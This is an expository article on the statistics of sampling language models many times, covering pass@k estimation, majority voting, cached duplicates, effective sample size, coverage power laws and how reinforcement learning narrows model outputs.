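# Best-of-N and Top-k Success Rates When Sampled Outputs Repeat Each Other

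## What counts as success when a system is sampled many times

Language models write by sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random. So two runs on the same task usually give different outputs, and one may be right and the other wrong. Researchers therefore run a system ten, a hundred or ten thousand times on one mathematics problem or programming task and report how it did over the whole batch. Each run is called an attempt, or sample, and its result is called an output.

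Success for a batch of sampled outputs can be defined in several ways. Coverage, which most papers write as pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Red-teamers use the same idea when they count the harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Selected accuracy is how often the single output that the user receives is correct. A selector picks that output. It can be a vote among the outputs, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), an AI judge, a test suite or a person. Best-of-N means drawing N outputs and keeping the one that the selector scores highest, although some papers use the name for coverage. Top-k success is the share of tasks with at least one success among the k outputs that the selector ranks highest.

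A hundred outputs can carry much less information than one might expect. Many may be near-duplicates that differ in wording but not in what the task scores. The attempts may also be dependent because something other than the task, such as a shared cache or messages between runs, links their results. A selector can also rank a poor output above a good one, so the good one goes unused.

### One pool, several scores

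In an invented example, a model attempts a mathematics problem twenty times, and the correct answer is 48. Eleven outputs give 42, four give 36, three give three other wrong numbers, and two give 48. A reward model then ranks all twenty. The top three outputs all reach 42 in slightly different words, and the two correct outputs rank fourth and eleventh.

| Measure | Result on this pool |
| --- | --- |
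| One output picked at random (pass@1) | correct 10% of the time |
| Five outputs picked at random (pass@5) | at least one correct 44.7% of the time |
| All twenty outputs | at least one correct |
| Output with the highest reward-model score | wrong |
| Output chosen by majority vote | wrong |
| Top three by reward-model score | none correct |
| Top five by reward-model score | one correct |

With k fixed at five, the same pool gives 0.447 for coverage, 0 for selected accuracy and 1 for top-k success. If the two correct outputs had been ranked twelfth and seventeenth, top-5 success would drop to 0, but coverage would stay at 0.447 because it ignores the ranking. A reward model that ranked at random would get a correct output into its top five 44.7% of the time, so a selector whose top-5 success falls below pass@5 is doing worse than chance.

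Repetition also affects the ranking. Removing two of the three near-identical 42s at the top moves the correct output from fourth place to second, so the top three now contain a success even though the reward model's scores have not changed.

The gaps are large on real benchmarks too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Codex-S, a version further trained on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With a hundred samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. Returning only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 percentage points out of the 40 that the extra samples made possible. Choosing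 by the sum of log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks the sample. A programmer with a test suite has such an oracle, so her success rate is close to pass@k. Someone using autocomplete has no tests and sees only one suggestion, so the relevant success rate is 44.5%.

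The label "pass@k" can also refer to different measures. *Top Pass* (2024), a paper on training a model to rank candidate programs, uses it for top-k success, which counts only the k programs that the ranker puts first. In one comparison, an earlier ranker, CodeRanker, reached 7.3% at k = 1 and 17.0% at k = 10, while Top Pass reached 9.7% and 18.2%. These figures measure the ranker and the program generator together, so the k = 10 results are not comparable with pass@10 over random draws.

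Whether coverage is worth knowing depends on how serious a failure is and whether anyone can recognise a success. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues that single-attempt success is what matters for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It also notes that, on a benchmark where nothing changes between runs, pass@k equals the expected success rate of a program that stores one successful sequence of actions and replays it blindly. A user who needs the agent to work every time needs to know the probability that all k attempts succeed, usually called pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) presents this measure alongside pass@k. On a task with a 90% success rate, five attempts almost certainly include a success, but all five succeed only 59% of the time.

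### The pass@k estimator

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The evaluator doesn't know p and must estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. One way is to draw exactly k outputs per task and count the tasks with at least one success, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or no.

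Chen and colleagues draw more outputs than k (they used n = 200 for k up to 100) and ask what share of all the possible sets of k outputs contains a success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) sets in all, and C(n − c, k) of them consist only of failures. The estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The pool above has n = 20 outputs, of which c = 2 are correct, and we draw k = 5. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five, 8,568 contain neither correct output. The other 6,936, or 0.447 of the total, contain at least one. We can check this by computing the probability that both correct outputs are among the fifteen not drawn, which is 15/20 × 14/19 = 0.553. Subtracting that from 1 also gives 0.447.

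The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole evaluation its average equals the true pass@k. The short argument is that any k attempts picked from n independent ones, without looking at the results, are themselves k independent attempts. Each such set contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all the sets leaves that expectation alone. (Statisticians call an average of this sort, over every subset of a given size, a U-statistic.) The algebraic proof in Chen and colleagues' appendix starts from the fact that c follows a binomial distribution. The probability of i successes contains the factor C(n, i), and

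C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i).

After that substitution, the expected share of all-failure sets is (1 − p)^k times the sum of the binomial probabilities for n − k attempts. That sum is 1, so the expected share is (1 − p)^k.

Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. On the pool, it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410 instead of 0.447. This calculation is equivalent to drawing five outputs *with* replacement, so the same failed output can turn up twice in one set. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. A laboratory that used this estimate could therefore see its model's score rise just because it had drawn more samples.

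The correct formula requires k ≤ n. With no successes it returns 0 for every k, which does not prove that the system cannot do the task, and when fewer than k attempts failed it returns exactly 1. It is also imprecise on a single task, so the score has to be averaged over many tasks to be usable. If the true p is 0.1, the approximate variance formula in *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) implies a standard error of about 0.22 for the 0.447 estimate, and the exact formula in Milletarì and Kundu gives 0.23.

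Averaging pass@k across problems gives a different result from computing pass@k with the average pass probability. HumanEval includes three problems that a 12-billion-parameter Codex passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Computing pass@10 for each and then averaging gives 0.63. Averaging the three probabilities first and computing pass@10 from the mean gives 0.99, because the easy problem raises the success rate used for the one that the model almost never solves.

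All of this assumes what *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) calls conditional independence, which means that, given a task's success probability p, every attempt is a separate draw with that same p. The value of p depends on the whole pipeline, so changing the prompt, sampling settings, time limit, answer-extraction script or scorer gives a new p and a new pass@k.

### Independent attempts that repeat each other

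Near-duplicates in a batch do not by themselves mean that the draws were dependent. A model that puts most of its probability on one answer will produce that answer repeatedly even when the draws are independent.

Suppose two hypothetical systems each attempt ten tasks. One has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The other always solves one task and always fails the other nine. Both have a pass@1 of 0.10, but with ten attempts per task the first reaches 0.65 and the second stays at 0.10. The estimator is correct for both. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, one more attempt after the first k adds p(1 − p)^k to coverage, which is the chance that the first k all fail and the next one succeeds. When p is 0 or 1, attempts after the first add nothing.

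The best sampling temperature can depend on k. Higher temperatures flatten the model's next-token probabilities, which makes outputs more varied. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the difference to diversity, since pass@k counts a set of samples as a success if any one of them is correct. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) write in *QuasiMoTTo* that independent samples keep repeating the same solutions, so solving a hard problem can take a very large k.

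Pass@k does not depend on how the wrong outputs are distributed. If the eleven 42s in the pool were eleven different wrong numbers, pass@5 would still be 0.447. The distribution does matter for a majority vote, because a wrong answer wins if it appears more often than the correct one.

An evaluator should not delete repeats from a batch of independent attempts before applying the formula. In this pool, deleting them removes fourteen outputs, thirteen of them failures, and leaves six distinct answers, one of them correct. With n = 6, c = 1 and k = 5, the formula then returns 0.83, nearly double the right value, because most of the failures are no longer counted.

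### Dependent attempts and the cached-copies example

Dependence between attempts removes the premise that made the estimator unbiased. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, lists independent and identically distributed trials among its assumptions for pass@k. Suppose an agent relies on an outside service that works on half of all days. When the service is up, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and when it is down, every attempt fails. The average success rate is 0.1, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 65% of the time. Ten attempts on the same day do so only 45% of the time, because on bad days all ten fail. When a shared condition moves the success rate up and down, true pass@k cannot exceed the value that the independence formula gives for the average success rate, because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p rises and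 good days therefore add less to coverage than bad days take away.

The most extreme shared condition is copying. An evaluator runs ten sessions of ten attempts on one task. Unknown to her, a cache stores the first response in each session and returns it for the nine requests that follow. Her log holds a hundred outputs, which are really ten generations with ten copies of each. One generation is correct, so ten outputs are marked correct. With n = 100, c = 10 and k = 10 the formula gives

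1 − C(90, 10) / C(100, 10) = 0.67.

One session out of ten succeeded. A run that returns ten cached copies of one generation succeeds whenever that generation is correct, which this evidence suggests is 10% of the time.

The formula gives the wrong answer because it assumes sets of ten drawn from the whole log without regard to session. Such a set contains 6.7 different generations on average, whereas a session contains one. The 0.67 is not a valid forecast for ten fresh attempts either. If p is 0.1, fresh attempts would give 0.65, and the two figures are close only by luck. Over many repetitions of this evaluation with copied outputs, the formula would average about 0.50, since 6.7 generations are fewer than ten.

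Deleting the copies is correct here, unlike in the pool, because they were never separate draws. That leaves her with ten generations, one of them correct. At k = 10 the formula can only return 0 or 1 (here it returns 1), so she needs more fresh generations to estimate pass@10. The observed success rate of 10% is still an unbiased estimate of pass@1, because dependence between outputs doesn't bias a plain average as long as each output, taken alone, is a proper draw from the model.

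Evaluation software has to deal with this hazard. *Caching*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, lists what must match before Inspect returns a stored response. The list includes the model, the prompt, the settings and the epoch number, which marks the repeat that a request belongs to, "for ensuring distinct generations per epoch". If a user turns off the epoch check, which takes one option, identical requests from different repeats receive the same stored response. Even with the check on, rerunning an unchanged evaluation with caching enabled returns the old responses until the cache expires, by default after a week. The epoch numbers match across the two runs, so pooling them would double n without adding any new draws.

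Twenty identical short answers could come from a model that strongly favors one answer or from a cache that returned the same answer each time. These cases need different treatment, and the outputs alone don't always distinguish them, so the evaluator has to check how the system produced the answers. Some samplers deliberately make each attempt depend on the others so that the attempts vary more. This can raise coverage above what independent sampling achieves, and such samplers need their own estimators.

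### Attempts grouped by task

Grouping results by task matters for the error bar on a benchmark average. Twenty attempts at each of twenty tasks give 400 results, but they cover only twenty tasks, so they are not 400 separate pieces of evidence about how good the system is.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated this case, drawing each task's success probability evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate came out at 0.4825 however they counted. Pooling the 400 results gave a standard error of 0.025. Keeping the task structure gave 0.073, almost three times as much. Their formula shows where the difference comes from:

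variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average sampling variance within a task) / number of tasks.

Running more attempts per task shrinks only the within-task term. If success probabilities are spread evenly, as in the simulation, unlimited attempts on twenty tasks would still leave a standard error of 0.065, while twenty attempts on each of forty tasks would reduce it to 0.048. The effective number of samples expresses this kind of loss as a single figure, which is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision.

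The larger error bar applies to claims about tasks like these. Someone who cares only about these twenty tasks can leave out the variance between them, which lowers the simulation's error to 0.020. Most people who quote a benchmark score mean the wider claim, probably without having decided to.

Results can also be correlated across tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that tasks within one application share menus and navigation patterns, so an agent tends to succeed or fail on them together, and confidence intervals that ignore this are far too narrow. The per-task estimates and their average are still unbiased if the attempts on each task are independent.

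### Unit tests counted as attempts

In programming benchmarks, a system can attempt each task several times, and each attempt is checked with unit tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which the evaluator treats unit tests as attempts. The evaluator takes one submission from a coding agent, sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that pass, and applies the pass@k estimator.

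The counterexample uses two submissions that each pass 40% of their tests. The first passes 4 of 10, so the misapplied pass@5 is 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976. The second passes 2 of 5, and because only three tests failed, any set of five must include a pass, which gives a score of 1.000. The second score is higher because its test suite is shorter. Both agents look close to perfect, although each made only one attempt and neither submission works.

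Counting each test as a separate attempt is wrong for two reasons. The tests all run against the same program, so they are far from independent attempts. And the task requires the whole program to work, so passing one test would not count as success even if the tests were perfectly independent.

Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents, each making eight attempts at every task in a synthetic benchmark of ten tasks. The misapplied formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98 and the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.12, though the order of the agents did not reverse. The researchers generated these data to stress the estimator, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate errors in published leaderboards. In their abstract, they attribute the error to "current implementations", but the faulty code they show comes from their own framework, CodeBench, and they don't survey other people's code. It seems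 fair to conclude that others could make the same mistake, but how often they do is unknown.

They call the corrected score reliability@k, but the name is misleading because the score is ordinary pass@k with n equal to the number of attempts. Like any pass@k, it rises with k, so it does not measure whether a single attempt will work. The paper's more informative real-world result comes from a trial on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with one attempt at each. The agent's patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average and resolved one of the five tasks.

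## Ten thousand samples per mathematics problem

Mathematics benchmarks suit studies of repeated sampling because software can check a final answer against a key with very little computation. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took 128 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and another 128 from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from each of two Meta models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Both models are now old, but the samples are still useful because there are so many of them, and anyone can download them from the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Monkey Business* dataset.

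On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, leaving two of the 128 problems unsolved. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores, but accuracy barely improved over the same range. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples, and the one that gained most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Where software can check a whole solution, the extra coverage did lead to more solved tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

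Checking only final answers also gives credit for lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's worked solutions to GSM8K problems, all with answers that matched the key, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90%. They did not check much weaker models this way, such as Pythia-160M, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. They also found a mistake in the key. One GSM8K problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races, and the key gives $3 when the right answer is $3.50. The 8B model answered $3 at least three times in its 10,000 samples, so its perfect coverage counts a wrong answer as a success. The 70B model never answered $3, and this is the only GSM8K problem it is recorded as never solving.

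Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, went back to these logs to ask why coverage and selection come apart.

| Benchmark and model | One sample | Coverage at 10,000 | Majority vote | Correlation ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.98 | not computed | 0.48 |
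| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.98 | not computed | 0.61 |

(The second 1.00 should be 0.99, since the 70B model matched the key on 127 of 128 problems.) Bay and Yearick left out voting on MATH because their software could not read answers written as boxed expressions. On GSM8K, voting raised the 8B model's score ten points above that of a single sample. On about seventeen problems, the vote still chose a wrong answer even though the 10,000 samples included a correct one.

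### Why more votes can make the answer worse

If the model gives answer a to a problem with probability p(a) on every sample, then a's share of the votes among n independent samples has mean p(a) and standard deviation √(p(a)(1 − p(a))/n). The standard deviation shrinks as n grows, so each answer's share converges to its probability. Once the shares are close enough to the probabilities, the model's most likely answer gets the most votes, even if its share is well under half.

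If that most likely answer is correct, the chance that the vote is right tends to 1. If it is wrong, the chance tends to 0, however many correct samples turn up along the way. An exact tie between the correct answer and its rival leaves the chance at one half, as a short proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time:

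| Samples | Coverage | Chance that the vote is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.996 | 0.25 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.02 |

Across a benchmark, voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. It applies to selectors that choose answers by frequency, and a reward model can exceed it if it ranks answers better than frequency does.

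Average voting accuracy can also rise before it falls. For example, a model might answer half of a benchmark's two-choice questions correctly 85% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Voting accuracy starts at 0.65 with one sample and rises to 0.69 with five, because accuracy on the easy questions improves quickly. Accuracy on the hard questions falls more slowly, and the average drops to 0.58 with 101 samples and approaches 0.50 as more are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits this finding to a 2024 paper by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues and proves that some mixtures of difficulty make the curve change direction infinitely many times.

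Average voting accuracy levels off in both of the real logs that Bay and Yearick studied, rather than falling as their title suggests. More samples do harm on individual problems where a wrong answer that might have lost a vote among five samples almost surely wins among thousands.

### Thirteen effective answers

Bay and Yearick used a second log to see how the answers themselves were distributed. Beeching, Tunstall and Rush released this log through Hugging Face in 2024. It contains samples from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model produced 256 samples per problem in each of five sessions, at a temperature of 0.8. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Coverage at 256 samples was 88%, while voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and changed little afterwards.

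The 256 answers to a typical problem were far from 256 different answers. Bay and Yearick measure this with the effective number of answers, which is

1 / (sum of squared answer frequencies).

If m answers are equally common, each has frequency 1/m and the formula gives m. If their frequencies are unequal, it gives less than m. In the pool of twenty outputs from the previous section, the six distinct answers appeared 11, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The squared frequencies add up to 144/400, or 0.36, so the pool has 1/0.36, or about 2.8, effective answers. The median for the 500 problems in the second log was about thirteen effective answers.

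Bay and Yearick call this distribution sharply concentrated, which seems too strong. A typical problem has thirteen effective answers, which means that the squared frequencies of its answers sum to 1/13. The answer that wins the vote can therefore have at most √(1/13), or about 28%, of the votes.

This scatter helps voting. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its samples, but voting solved 45%. The other 25 percentage points come from problems that the model usually gets wrong, where the wrong answers vary enough that the correct answer is still the most common. Requiring an outright majority would reduce voting's score to 20%.

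The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the two leading answers, so the effective number of answers is a poor guide to it, although Bay and Yearick suggest using it that way. If one answer has probability 0.25 and 75 others have 0.01 each, there are about 14 effective answers, and about twenty votes will usually put the leader clearly ahead. If instead the leader has 0.20, the runner-up 0.15, and 65 others 0.01 each, the effective number is still about 14, but after n votes the leader's margin over the runner-up averages 0.05n with a standard deviation of about 0.59√n. It then takes more than 550 votes for the average margin to reach twice the standard deviation.

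Bay and Yearick also recommend spreading the answers out, for example with a higher temperature or varied prompts, to raise the limit on voting. They have registered a test of this prediction but have not run it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the prediction. More spread tends to improve coverage, because any chance of a correct answer helps. But voting improves only if the correct answer becomes more common than every other answer, and more spread can just as easily make it rank lower. Training can also change the spread, usually by narrowing it.

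### What ten thousand samples are worth

Bay and Yearick's other main claim is that, for estimating accuracy on a benchmark, ten thousand samples of one problem give about as much information as two independent samples. The formula comes from survey statistics. People in one household tend to answer alike, so a pollster learns less from interviewing five of them than from interviewing five strangers. Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) gave the standard correction for this.

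Let Y₁ to Yₙ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a failed one. Each is correct with probability s, and any two have correlation ρ. Then each has variance s(1 − s), and each pair has covariance ρs(1 − s). The variance of the total adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) = ns(1 − s) + n(n − 1)ρs(1 − s).

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

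An average of m independent attempts has variance s(1 − s)/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the effective number of samples. Dividing the top and bottom by n gives 1/(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). As n grows, 1/n vanishes and the expression tends to 1/ρ. At the 0.47 that Bay and Yearick estimated for the 8B model on GSM8K, two samples are worth 1.36 independent ones, ten are worth 1.91, and ten thousand are worth 2.13.

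Other papers use the same formula for related quantities. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to repeated ratings by one model. In the most correlated case, going from ten ratings to twenty raises the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine judge models whose errors overlap.

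The arithmetic is right, but the 0.47 has nothing to do with outputs that repeat each other. Let θ be the model's success rate on a problem, which varies from one problem to the next. Pick a problem at random and attempt it twice. Given θ, the attempts are independent and both succeed with probability θ². Averaged over problems, both succeed with probability E[θ²], so their covariance is E[θ²] − s², which is the variance of θ. Therefore

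ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

The two attempts agree more often than chance because both are at the same problem, and some problems are easier than others. If a model solved every problem half of the time and otherwise gave one fixed wrong answer, ρ would be 0 even though its outputs would repeat constantly. If it always solved half of the problems and never solved the others, giving a different wrong answer each time, ρ would be 1.

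Bay and Yearick separate the two sources of correlation themselves. They write ρ_b for the part due to differences between problems and ρ_w for dependence between runs on the same problem:

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w.

The five sessions in the second log let them estimate ρ_w by checking whether a problem's success rate varied between sessions by more than sampling noise. It hardly did, and they put ρ_w at about 0.0007 and ρ_b at 0.402. Their label for this data, "dependent-draw log", is misleading because the samples behaved almost exactly like independent draws. Even if the 0.0007 is accurate, 256 attempts at one problem are equivalent to about 217 independent ones.

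Whether ten thousand samples are worth two thus depends on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim about these problems only or about problems like them, the distinction behind the two error bars in the previous section. In this comparison, an "independent sample" means one attempt at a freshly chosen problem. The formulas above give these standard errors for the 8B model's accuracy on the 128 GSM8K problems:

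| Samples per problem | Effective number per problem | Standard error for new problems of the same kind | Standard error for these 128 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 2.13 | 0.026 | 0.0003 |

The last column counts only the noise within each problem, which has variance s(1 − s)(1 − ρ)/n on average. This is the error in estimating the model's success rate on these 128 problems alone. Every extra sample reduces it, and it falls a hundredfold over the range of the table. For estimating the success rate on grade-school problems in general, ten thousand attempts at each of the 128 problems are as informative as one attempt at each of 272 different problems.

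Bay and Yearick limit the claim to estimating a benchmark, in both the body and the conclusion of their paper, and say it does not concern repeated tries at one problem. But a reader who saw only the words "ten thousand attempts on a single problem buy the precision of about two" could think the claim was about measuring the model's success rate on that problem. That would be false, because Brown and colleagues drew the samples independently, so the effective sample size for measuring that rate is ten thousand.

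Their practical advice is to draw about 1/ρ samples per problem, roughly two, and spend the rest of the budget on new problems. Adding problems is sound advice for anyone who wants to generalize. But two samples per problem give less than two thirds of the available precision, so on a benchmark of fixed size it is worth drawing about ten. If obtaining new problems uses none of the budget, one attempt at each problem is better than two attempts at each of half as many.

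### Why average accuracy cannot predict coverage

As the previous section showed, two systems with the same pass@1 can differ widely in coverage, so the formula for independent attempts with one common success rate can be far off. If a model always solves half of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half, the formula gives a coverage of 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999 for ten samples, but the actual coverage is 0.5 for any number of samples.

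The same error appears with real data in the MATH log. The 8B model's average accuracy was 0.27, so the formula predicts coverage of 1 − 0.73¹⁰⁰ at 100 samples, which differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. Measured coverage was 0.829, with about 22 of the 128 problems still unsolved.

Knowing the correlation as well as the average still leaves a wide range of possible success-rate distributions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses these two quantities to bound the accuracy of voting on questions with two possible answers. For an average of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48, the paper's bounds allow the model to solve anywhere from 7% to 48% of the problems more than half of the time. Coverage over many samples depends on another feature of the distribution, the number of problems with success rates very close to zero.

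### What doubling the budget buys

On a single problem, doubling the number of attempts squares the chance that they all fail, so a 10% chance of failure becomes 1%. Coverage on whole benchmarks rises far more slowly. Brown and colleagues could often fit the logarithm of coverage with a power of the number of samples, although the fit was poor for some models and tasks. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that average progress is slow despite exponential progress on every problem because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures.

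A Beta distribution makes this concrete. It is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). A small α means that many problems have success rates near zero. To find the average chance that k attempts all fail, we multiply the density by (1 − θ)^k and integrate. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the result is a ratio of two Beta functions, the integrals that normalize such densities:

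miss rate = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large k, the last ratio approaches k^(−α), so the miss rate is approximately a constant times k^(−α). Intuitively, k attempts solve most problems with success rates well above 1/k and few of those with rates well below it. The share of problems with success rates below 1/k is also proportional to k^(−α).

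Doubling the budget therefore multiplies the miss rate by 2^(−α):

| α | Unsolved share after doubling the samples | Budget needed to halve the unsolved share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% of what it was | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16 times |

On MATH, the share of problems the 8B model left unsolved fell from 17.1% to 1.56% as the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000. A power law through those two points has α of about 0.52, so the model solved roughly 30% of the remaining problems each time the number of samples doubled.

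Estimating α from the average and the correlation gives a different result. For a Beta distribution, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), so an average of 0.27 and a ρ of 0.48 imply an α of about 0.29. That α predicts seven unsolved problems at 10,000 samples, but the log has two. With only 128 problems, this difference doesn't rule out a Beta distribution, but it shows that the average and the correlation are a poor guide to the hardest few problems.

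Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves like θ^(b−1). The distribution can have any shape elsewhere, so it need not be a Beta distribution. They checked this with the Pythia models' samples on MATH. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, as expected for independent samples, and the success rates had the required tail near zero. The power law fails without this tail, as they found for one model under repeated jailbreak attempts. It also fails if the model has no chance of solving some problems, because coverage then levels off below 1.

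An evaluator cannot easily tell which of these situations she is in, because a problem with no success in 10,000 samples may have a success rate of one in a million or of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the measured success rates and the number of problems too hard to measure, then use it to forecast coverage at larger budgets. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the coverage curve. The forecast still depends on the distribution having the right shape where there is no data.

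### Newer models

Bay and Yearick's paper is a preprint, and its evidence about answer distributions comes from one model with a billion parameters on one benchmark. Nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on a model from 2025 or 2026, though some later papers test parts of it.

*Best-of-∞* (2025), which uses "best-of-N" to mean majority voting, plots the voting accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on four datasets against the limit for infinitely many samples. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) reports that on problems from AIME, an American high-school contest, voting accuracy did not improve between 100 and 2,000 samples, while the accuracy of picking the output with the highest reward-model score tended to fall. Both results fit the account of voting above.

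The gap between coverage and selection also appears in newer and smaller studies. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) finds substantial gaps at 16 samples for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (2025) and two older models. On the paper's 441 hard problems, a selector called WSC closed only 12.54% of the gap between voting accuracy and coverage. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies a task outside mathematics, in which a model gives the coordinates of an item on a screen. Eight samples raised coverage 5.1 to 11.0 points above the accuracy of a single output generated without random sampling. On items where only the extra samples were right, the correct coordinates often appeared just once or twice among the eight, too rarely for a selector based on agreement to find them.

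The gap between coverage and voting can be small. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) compares the two for three models, including Qwen3-4B, on five benchmarks. Coverage was higher in every case, but the median difference was only 4.2 points. The attempts were dependent because the sampling method copies promising partial solutions and drops weak ones during a run. This figure is therefore not very comparable to the 43-point gap on MATH-500, since related attempts are less likely to include a correct answer that voting misses.

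## The same model before and after reinforcement learning

A language model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Developers often train it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, software checks each final answer, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. This usually raises pass@1. It can also make the outputs more alike, and in several experiments the base model solved more problems than the trained one when both had a hundred or more attempts at each problem.

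Two coverage curves can cross, as in this invented example. The trained model, A, always solves half of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest. The base model, B, solves each problem one time in ten. A's coverage is 0.5 for every k, and B's is 1 − 0.9^k.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
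| 20 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

B's success rate passes A's at the seventh attempt. This lead is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct output, because a majority vote will usually miss an answer that appears one time in ten.

### How training narrows the outputs

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, GRPO draws a group of outputs, often eight, and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. It then computes an advantage for each output:

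advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Outputs with positive advantages become more likely, and those with negative advantages become less likely.

A correct output that is already common turns up in more groups, so GRPO reinforces it more often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy setting with three correct outputs, where most of the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a choice among several equally good actions and one bad one. Training concentrates the probability on one good action unless there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the good actions keep their original proportions, so training still adds no variety.

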